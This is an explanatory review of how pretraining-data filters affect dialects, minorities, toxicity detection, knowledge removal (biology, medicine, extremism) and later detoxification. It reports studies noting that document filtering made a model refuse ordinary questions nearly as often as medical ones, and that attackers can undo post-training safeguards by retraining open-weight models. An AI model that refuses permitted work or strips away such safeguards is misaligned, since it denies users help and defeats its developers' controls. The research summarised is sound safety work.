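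Two of the three exceptions were trained to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia, which is surprising because an encyclopedia seems the standard least likely to favour a spoken dialect. One possible explanation is that lists of rappers' names look a bit like encyclopedia entries. The native speakers had found real dialect features in less than a third of the C4 documents with probabilities above 80%, so this experiment may partly show how filters treat song lyrics and lists of artists.

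A second experiment used text of known origin: transcribed conversations with Black speakers, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the sixteen filters scored the conversations higher than the other two, and twelve scored the tweets above the lyrics, so genre clearly affects the scores, not only dialect. The experiment had no matching conversations with white speakers, so it cannot show how much the filters penalise the dialect itself. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because transcripts of natural conversation are rare on the web.

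Their counts also suggest that an aggressive quality filter can remove much more of a dialect than a list of rude words does. African American English made up an estimated 0.03% of FineWeb, based on a sample. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as highly educational, it made up 0.0009%, about a thirtieth as much. C4's word list cut the dialect's share by a little over a third. Much of what the educational filter removed must have been lyrics and spam that nobody would call educational, but a developer who trains mainly on such a corpus will still have very little of the dialect.

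### Schools, wealth and occupation

Quality filters can also disadvantage people who write standard English. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favours text like Wikipedia and books, and applied it to 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are a good test because they share a genre while their writers' circumstances vary, and census data are available for the area around each school.

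Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from places that were more urban, better educated or wealthier, but each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where the share of the county's population living in urban areas was 14 points higher, the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, home values were twice as high, or the school was four times as large.

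These effects add up, as in a comparison of two hypothetical schools. The first is in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and the second is in a wholly rural county where 15% do. The first school has four times as many students, and homes near it cost four times as much. Based on the published estimates, its average score would be about 13 points higher, with 6.9 points from location, 2.7 from education, 2 from home values and 1.2 from school size. These are extreme cases, and most pairs of schools will have closer scores. All the measured features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

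An article's subject affected its score more than its place of origin did. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. An article in which a graduating student recalled a "crazy, obnoxious and silly" English class and advised younger students to stay awake scored 0.001 out of 1.

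Gururangan and colleagues found no significant effect from the share of Black students when they added each school's racial make-up to the calculation, although the findings on dialect might suggest one. Student journalists probably write mostly in standard English, which would leave little dialect for the filter to penalise. The separate effects of wealth and location are uncertain, because neither home values nor rural location remained significant when the researchers added the county's Republican vote, which tends to be higher in rural areas.

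The filter's scores did not closely track other measures of good writing, which makes it hard to defend as a way of removing worse text. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got similar scores, and an article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93. Among essays from an English exam, the score depended far more on the question than on the examiners' mark. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while those about travelling with a tour guide averaged 0.05, probably because they relied on personal experience. Even Pulitzer Prize winners scored badly if they wrote poetry or plays. Such a filter can discard a teenager's farewell to her classmates and keep a conspiracy theory written in the style of a news report, so it is poorly suited to keeping fanatical text out of a model.

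In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of research to the wider web. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves, and used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and countries. They also ran ten filters on a random page from each site. One filter was a set of rules from DeepMind's language model Gopher, which removes pages based on features such as length, repetition and the number of symbols. The table shows how often these rules removed a page.

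| Grouping | Removed least often | Removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the site | law (19%), finance (20%) | women's fashion (47%), furniture and jewellery (42%) |
| Owner's role | counsellor (16%), psychotherapist (17%) | jewellery designer (42%), illustrator (38%) |
| Region | North America (26%), Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%), Southern Asia (30%) |

Removal rates differ by at most five points between regions, but by 26 between counsellors and jewellery designers. Lucy and colleagues read samples from the topics that filters removed most and found many pages of product names and specifications, some of which had probably relied on pictures. A jewellery designer shows her work instead of writing paragraphs about it as a counsellor does. Removing a list of ring sizes isn't very unfair to the designer, but the remaining training text will contain more from people who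 write for a living than from people who make things.

In some cases, the regional gap comes from language detection instead. Detectors can discard English pages from countries where English is not the main language, because they treat every page as being in a single language. They could discard a Moroccan site that mixes English with French or Arabic for this reason alone, regardless of its quality or toxicity.

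### Text about minorities

Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity term and measured how strongly each was associated with removal from C4. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association, well above words for race or ethnicity. When they read a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

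These figures also mean that most of the removed pages were offensive or sexual, and removing those might help a model. Suppose that a corpus has 1,000 pages mentioning lesbians, of which 400 are pornographic. A filter removes 400 pages, of which 88, or 22%, are harmless. The other 312 are pornographic, so 88 of the 600 remaining pages are pornographic, and the share of pornography has fallen from 40% to about 15%. (All the numbers except the 22% are invented.) A model trained on the filtered corpus would have less information about lesbians, but a smaller share of it would come from pornography. Removing ordinary conversation in a dialect has no such benefit, because a model would need that conversation to learn the dialect.

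The most detailed recent study of text about minorities is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026). They searched 102,727 Common Crawl documents for sentences that mention a person's gender or region of origin, then ran four pretraining filters on those sentences: the Hatebase list of slurs, C4's word list (mostly sexual terms), the Dolma toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier based on a model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrails for finished systems: Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge, which was published with an academic safety test.

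The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged. It omits HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

| Sentences mentioning | Hatebase | C4 word list | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
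| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 5.4 | 66.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 3.0 | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but their figures do not support this for the filters. Nearly all of the filters' excess flagging comes from C4's word list, which flagged transgender mentions 1.6 times as often as cisgender ones. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and Western Europeans more often than any Central American group. The Dolma classifier flagged men and women at nearly the same rate. The evidence against the guardrails is stronger,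 because all three flagged women more often than men and transgender people more often than cisgender people, though two of them flagged non-binary people less often than men. Two guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, also agreed moderately with C4's word list, which suggests that sexual content explains part of the pattern.

Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated these percentages among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. C4's word list therefore removed 77% of the flagged sentences about transgender people, not 77% of all sentences about them. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's broader sample, the same word list removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions.

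A word list can account for a larger share of one group's flagged sentences even when it removes fewer sentences about that group. Suppose the filters check 1,000 sentences about lawyers and 1,000 about nurses. They flag 100 of the sentences about lawyers, 50 of them because of the sexual word list, and 20 of the sentences about nurses, 15 of them because of that list. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is 50% for lawyers and 75% for nurses, although it removed more than three times as many sentences about lawyers. The published rates do not rule out a similar reversal for transgender and cisgender people.

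The four filters' rates for men add up to 76.9%. If each sentence in the flagged set had triggered at least one filter, the rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. Some sentences must therefore have entered the set another way, perhaps through a different filter or threshold, and the rates are hard to interpret precisely without knowing how.

Some of the groups were also small. The regional comparison used 9,975 sentences and included any region with at least 50. The appendix gives percentages without group sizes, but the percentages are consistent with 63 sentences for Eastern Europe and 55 for gender-nonconforming people. The error margins are calculated as if every sentence were independent, so a hundred near-identical sentences from one website would count a hundred times. This may matter for Central America, where a list of sexual words matched 99.3% of the sentences and the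 Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. Repetitive advertising for pornography or escorts would produce figures like these, although the audit does not describe the sentences.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. One example was a line from a review that described a "blonde baby dyke" and an African American drag queen as a story's most compelling characters. A high proportion of false alarms is expected when harmful text is rare.

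The 88.5% figure cannot be applied to the web as a whole, because the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. These are likely to be the doubtful cases, and readers would probably have kept fewer of the sentences that every system flagged. The two student interns agreed 85% of the time, but their reasons sometimes conflicted. They recommended removing one advertisement for sex work because it objectified the workers, and keeping another because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Two people cannot settle such a question for everybody, and Stranisci and colleagues describe the exercise as a first pass.

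### What the loss does to a model

Dodge and colleagues expected that a model trained on C4 would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, for example in translation or search, but they did not train a model to test this. Their expectation is reasonable, because a model that has rarely seen a construction will give it a low probability and may misinterpret it. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list changed both how much African American English remained and which of its features did. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before the list was applied and much less frequent afterwards. A model trained on the remaining text would therefore learn a somewhat distorted version of the dialect.

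Filtering had a small, well-documented effect on Google's T5 model. T5 splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which its makers built from the filtered C4 corpus. C4 did not contain the word "sex", so the vocabulary lacks it too, and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

The best-known evidence on performance is *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). Stranisci and colleagues cite it as showing that filtering by identity markers can make a model work less well for the people those markers describe. Models have since become far larger and learn from far more text, so a modern model might learn enough African American English from novels, lyrics and social media to compensate for what a filter removed. To measure the loss, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the filter and one without,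 and test both on text by native speakers of the dialect.

Dodge and colleagues found a link between the text that filters left in C4 and a model's associations. They asked a T5-based question-answering model about pairs of people from different ethnic groups, for instance which one was a bad driver, when nothing in the question indicated the answer. The model tended to choose favourable answers for "Jewish" and unfavourable ones for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". They acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause and effect, but it suggests that the mix of remaining text about a group deserves as much attention as the amount.

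Restoring the deleted dialect text would not be a simple remedy. The three native speakers judged 28.9% of the dialect texts still in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce. They thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes, but rarely agreed on which ones. Deas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Those users may well want a chatbot to understand how they speak without imitating it, so a developer would need to test what the model understands separately from what it tends to write.

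## What a filtered model no longer knows or recognises

Training otherwise identical models on differently filtered text is expensive, so researchers use fairly small models. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters and separately measured how well the models detected toxic text and how much of it they wrote. More recent experiments have removed biology and medicine from the training data. None of these studies tested what a model knows about extremism or whether it adheres to an ideology, but they show which kinds of knowledge a filter can remove.

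### Less toxic output, weaker detection

Longpre and colleagues started with C4 without its word list and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, research papers and web pages. They scored the documents with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and trained a new model for each threshold they tried, from 0.95 down to 0.3. For other models they used a quality classifier from Google that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Its scores run from 0 for high quality to 1 for low quality, so a lower threshold is stricter for both filters. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the least toxic or the highest-quality text.

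The researchers measured toxic output by having each model write many continuations of the same prompts and scoring these with Perspective. They measured detection by training each model further on labelled examples of stereotypes and hate speech, then checking how well it separated toxic from harmless text it had not seen. They also tested the models on questions about subjects ranging from biomedicine to common sense. The table shows the results for C4, as percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

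| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Quality, 0.975 | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
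| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Highest-quality text removed | 73% | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |

The strictest toxicity filter reduced the model's chance of writing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a harmless prompt from 42% to 20%. However, Perspective was used both to filter the training text and to score the output, so the test misses the same kinds of harmful text as the filter, which could include a polite defence of ethnic cleansing.

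Most of the losses in detection are small. Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs, and their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by almost two points on one of the four detection tests. The evidence that filtering weakens detection is more convincing than the evidence of how much, because filtering at every toxicity threshold lowered the average detection score for both C4 and the Pile.

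The 5.2% loss at the strictest threshold is harder to dismiss as chance. It came mainly from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately hard-to-classify hate speech that includes derogatory and dehumanising statements. On its hardest round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect separation. On Toxigen, a collection of subtle and implied hostility towards minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Perspective often misses implied hostility, so the filter probably left much of it in the training text for the model to learn from.

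### Why the quality filter had different effects

The quality filter raised toxic output even though it removed text that the classifier scored as lower quality. The books in the Pile may explain this, because they scored above average for quality but also for profanity, toxicity and sexual content. A filter that favours text resembling books can keep a lot of swearing while discarding advertisements and garbled pages, so toxic text may make up more of what remains. When Longpre and colleagues removed the books from the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2% and toxicity detection by 1.3%. Removing Wikipedia raised toxic output by 4.2%.

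This explanation is incomplete, because removing the highest-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output, by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues concede that a single quality score cannot account for that result.

"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" suggests that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering by leaving less text to learn from. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the strictest quality filter discarded 54% of C4 and still improved the answers slightly, while the strictest toxicity filter discarded 39% and made them worse. The documents that Perspective scored as highly toxic were also much longer than average and tended to score higher for quality, so deleting them probably removed a lot of informative writing.

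The scores for detection and question answering come from models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. The models still differed at detection after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, and Longpre and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reduce the effects of filtering but not eliminate them. But they measured toxic output without fine-tuning, so their experiment cannot show how much of the large reduction in toxic output would remain after a developer turned the base model into a chatbot. They recommend that developers prioritise detection during pretraining, since other methods can reduce toxic output later.

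### Removing dangerous biology

Toxicity filtering weakened detection by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material deliberately, to test whether filtering could keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. Such models need unusually durable safeguards because users can retrain them however they like and the developer cannot recall the copies.

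The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant biology. Their strong filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They repeated some documents when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

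This filter was deliberately crude. For the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised and instructional text, the team also tried a weaker version in which a classifier checked every document that the term list had caught. The term list alone removed 9.36% of the documents in this portion and the two-step version removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the list would have deleted.

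A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, whereas random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test that never showed a model the options together, and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or academic subjects outside biology. The researchers warn, however, that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

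The ignorance was also hard to reverse. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing subject, even when the team trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps because they suppress knowledge that the model still has. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to quickly undo one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, but it had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

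The filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore retrieve much of what its developer had removed, as long as the information is easy to find. Circuit breaking blocked answers drawn from the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

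### Deleting words instead of documents

O'Brien and colleagues had to discard a whole document to remove a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve everything else, including biology. One of their example documents describes a water-saving method of growing vegetables and mentions in passing that it reduces the risk from *E. coli* and salmonella. A token filter can remove just the part about disease, whereas a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article.

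Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to decide whether it is medical, since "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program. They tried two treatments. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal skips that training too, and replaces the tokens with a placeholder so that they never appear in the input.

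Rathi and Radford trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, measured how well each one predicted medical text, and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For their largest model, removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times. The exact figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain, because the models span only about two orders of magnitude in computing power and the calculation presumably extends a trend beyond the smallest of them. Removal would still have caused the larger slowdown even if the estimate were considerably off.

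On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions, the models filtered by token were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. They sometimes gave fluent but false answers instead of admitting ignorance, such as the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

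A model that knows nothing about a subject might also be hard to train to handle it safely. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

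Rathi and Radford think token removal helped because a model that had never seen medical terms could recognise medical text just by separating unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. The filtered models struggled when they had to distinguish between medical fields, in this case neurology and infectious disease.

### Two kinds of knowledge about extremism

How far these results apply to extremism depends on what a developer wants the model not to know. Operational knowledge covers how to carry out an attack, such as how to build a bomb or buy the parts undetected. Interpretive knowledge is what someone needs to understand extremist material, including what its symbols and coded language mean, the history it refers to, and how recruiters approach people. A developer may reasonably want a public chatbot to lack operational knowledge, but a chatbot that lacks interpretive knowledge could help an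 extremist because it doesn't recognise the request as extremist.

Operational knowledge, like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed, consists of precise facts, appears in relatively few documents, and often has a technical vocabulary. Their results give good reason to expect that a filter could keep much of this knowledge out of a model of similar size. The effect on the largest current models is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

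Interpretive knowledge is harder to separate from the rest of the language. Neo-Nazis use "88" to mean "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but 88 is also the number of keys on a piano. A model trained without neo-Nazi text would still see the number constantly, so the number would be familiar to it, unlike a drug name to a model trained without medical text. Rathi and Radford similarly point out that a model filtered for toxicity will have seen the words in a toxic sentence, but not their toxic use. A model that didn't know the neo-Nazi meaning of "88" might design a club badge with the number on it if asked, and might invent an innocent explanation if asked what it meant.

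A developer could solve part of this problem by adding a glossary of extremist symbols to the prompt or letting the model look them up, since filtered models can use information they are given. But a glossary would miss any symbol that nobody has listed yet, and extremist groups can adopt new ones to avoid detection. Looking symbols up helps only if something prompts the model to check a number that looks ordinary.

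Real extremist documents require a lot of interpretation. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from the open Dolma corpus. They gave several language models three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers. The most conservative of these models flagged 390 documents as meeting at least one definition. A separate model, used to check the results, confirmed 217 of them, or about 0.11% of the sample.

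Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 confirmed documents closely.

| Expert's verdict | Documents |
|---|---|
| Extremist (nine right-wing, one left-wing) | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 6 |
| News about extremism or terrorism | 4 |
| Highly partisan or violent, but not extremist | 4 |
| Unclear without more local context | 4 |
| Attempt to make extreme ideas seem mainstream | 1 |
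| Harmless | 1 |

Two language models had labelled all 30 documents extremist, but the expert agreed on only a third of them. If the same proportion held for all 217, about four documents in 10,000 would be extremist, although 30 documents are too few for a reliable estimate. Nikolaev and Mattheis present their figures as a lower bound because they had no good way to count the extremist texts that the models missed. They conclude that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech.

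Even the expert could not classify four of the texts, which discussed local politics outside Europe and the English-speaking world. A model would also need considerable interpretive knowledge to recognise the purpose of the document that tried to make extreme ideas seem mainstream, because writers often design such material to stay within the rules of online platforms. None of the 30 documents contained a jihadist narrative, possibly because technology companies have removed jihadist material more strictly than other kinds. If the whole corpus is similar, a model trained on it will encounter much more right-wing extremism than jihadism, even if its developer applies no filter for extremism.

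These errors also make extremism harder to filter than medicine. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, called F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Rathi and Radford's classifier for medical documents had an F1 of 0.94. The precision and recall of Mendu and colleagues' language-model judge give an F1 of about 0.66 for hate and violence. The two tests used different kinds of labels, so the comparison is rough. But when Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their classifier's output, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also deletes more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues deleted too much biology without measurable harm to performance in other subjects, but an equally crude list of extremist terms would delete the journalism and history from which a model could learn what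 those terms mean.

### Does a model need the original propaganda?

A supporter of filtering could accept all this and still want to delete the propaganda itself. Encyclopedias, court reports and works of history explain what "88" means and how the Khmer Rouge recruited teenagers, so a model might learn from them how to interpret propaganda. Deleting the originals would also reduce the risk that a model memorises propaganda and repeats it without comment. Nikolaev and Mattheis regard this as a real danger even when a corpus contains only a little propaganda.

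Some evidence weighs against relying on secondary sources alone. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filters probably left plenty of writing about hate speech in the corpus, but the filtered models were still worse at detecting toxic text. The model that saw a higher proportion of toxic text detected it best. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 experiment with posts from the forum 4chan as showing a similar effect. Nikolaev and Mattheis add that language models already have difficulty identifying fringe political positions because they have seen so few examples. Historians usually quote only a sentence or two from a pamphlet. That may teach a model the slogan, but not how a recruiter moves from sympathy to hatred over several pages.

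The developer could filter only the chatbot's training data and leave detection to a guardrail. But the guardrail is usually a language model too, and it would need to have learned from the kind of text that was removed from the chatbot's data. The chatbot would also depend completely on the guardrail for requests like the one about the badge.

Loss masking might offer a compromise, because it keeps a recruitment pamphlet in the training data without training the model to write one. Rathi and Radford suspect that a model trained this way still forms some internal representation of the masked text, which was a drawback for their purpose but would be an advantage here. They tested loss masking only on medicine, where the model lost less knowledge than it did when the text was removed entirely.

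Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether to delete extremist text or keep it with proper context. They studied the corpus, and Stranisci and colleagues (2026) audited the filters, but neither team trained a model on the filtered text. Researchers could settle much of the question by training one model on everything, a second without the propaganda, and a third without either the propaganda or the writing about it. They could then give all three models leaflets from a movement that appeared after the models' training ended. If the second model recognised the leaflets as well as the first, developers would lose little by deleting the propaganda.

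## What a filtered model is inclined to say and do

Developers who filter toxic text mostly want the model to write less of it. Filtering does reduce it in base models, where the strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried roughly halved toxic output. But most people use chatbots, which are base models that developers have changed further in post-training, and a filter that improves the base model could make no difference to the chatbot or even make it worse.

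### Two tests of toxic output

To measure toxic output, researchers usually give a model the beginning of a sentence and score what it writes next. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored their toxicity with Perspective. They chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale, cut each one in half, and used the first halves as prompts. About 77,000 of the 100,000 prompts are harmless by themselves, because the offensive part of a sentence is usually in only one half.

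A model continues each prompt 25 times, and each continuation gets a toxicity score. One measure takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these over all prompts. Another is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, that share was 48% of the harmless prompts. The share can be high even when toxic continuations are rare. If all harmless prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, a model would reach 48% with only 2.6% of its continuations toxic (1 − 0.974²⁵).

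The text a model learns from has a large effect on these scores. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages, the 48% fell to 23%, and when they used toxic pages instead, it rose to 77%. Preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of obscenities and slurs only reduced the original 48% to 43%.

Perspective's scores are less reliable for a model's writing than for a person's. Three of the researchers rated samples of text themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the passages by GPT-2.

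The other common test, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), covers hostility without rude words. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote its 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. Only 1.8% contain a slur or a swear word. One toxic example says that members of a group "have been bred to be good at sports" and entertainment but not much else. The team made GPT-3 word some of the statements to mislead a hate-speech classifier, in order to include especially difficult cases.

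Hartvigsen and colleagues designed ToxiGen to train and test classifiers. Other researchers now also use its statements as prompts for language models and score the continuations with Perspective. Perspective is an odd choice because, like other classifiers, it had misclassified such statements. It may give a low score to a continuation that is as subtle as its prompt.

A model can do well on both tests just by being polite. Neither measures whether a model endorses a doctrine, or whether it would abandon it when shown contrary evidence. Researchers still use RealToxicityPrompts, though some have replaced the scorer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes an experiment that used an open classifier instead of Perspective.

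### Why more toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They expected this to make the base model more toxic but also make the toxicity easier to remove in post-training. They based this expectation on how models represent concepts.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction, and text expressing more of the concept produces activations further along it. A model has many more concepts than coordinates, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its overlap with whichever other concept overlaps with it most:

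Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length one in the direction of concept i. The dot product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. The formula ignores the sign because opposite arrows lie on the same line, so a model can't move along one without moving along the other.

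As a two-dimensional example, three lines that cross at one point on a sheet of paper can represent toxicity, medicine and sport. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are 60 degrees apart and each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. The three concepts can't all have a lower entanglement than that in two dimensions. If the lines for medicine and sport are instead only 20 degrees apart, and the line for toxicity is 80 degrees from both, toxicity has an entanglement of 0.17, while medicine and sport each have 0.94.

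The angles matter for steering, which means shifting a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. In the evenly spaced arrangement, moving the activations ten units away from toxicity also moves them five units along the medicine direction. In the other arrangement, the same shift moves them only 1.7 units along it, so a developer can steer harder before the model starts to write nonsense about medicine, but medicine and sport are difficult to adjust separately.

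Li and colleagues suspected that a concept gets a more distinct direction if the training data contains more examples of it. They first tested this on a tiny model that had to represent twelve patterns with four coordinates. Four of the patterns were scarce in its training data. As the team made these four more common, the patterns' entanglement fell until it was close to the average for the other eight. The team repeated the training ten times with different random starting points.

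### Adding 4chan to a training corpus

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of C4, the filtered web corpus, and added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions on what people can say. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step. C4 still contains some toxic pages, so the experiment compares a little toxic text with a lot of it. The models with more 4chan also trained on more text in total, which ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

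The team did not measure entanglement in these larger models, because nobody knows how many concepts such a model represents. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none. This gain is small, but more parts of the model reached high accuracy, which matters because the team steered only the 30 most useful parts. More accurate probes show that toxic and harmless text are easier to separate, but not that the direction for toxicity is further from those for unrelated concepts, so the entanglement explanation is still partly conjecture.

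To reduce toxicity, the researchers then gave the models a written instruction to be respectful, steered them at three strengths, trained them on example answers, or used preference training, which relies on ratings of competing answers. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the last two columns show the models' average loss when predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

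| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
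| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic on both tests than the model trained without it, but after every treatment it was the less toxic of the two. The benefit did not keep growing with more 4chan, as the ToxiGen score after preference training rose from 26.9 with 15% 4chan to 29.3 with 20%. Li and colleagues warn that the best share would probably differ for other models. They say they included 25% only to make sure they had gone past the best share.

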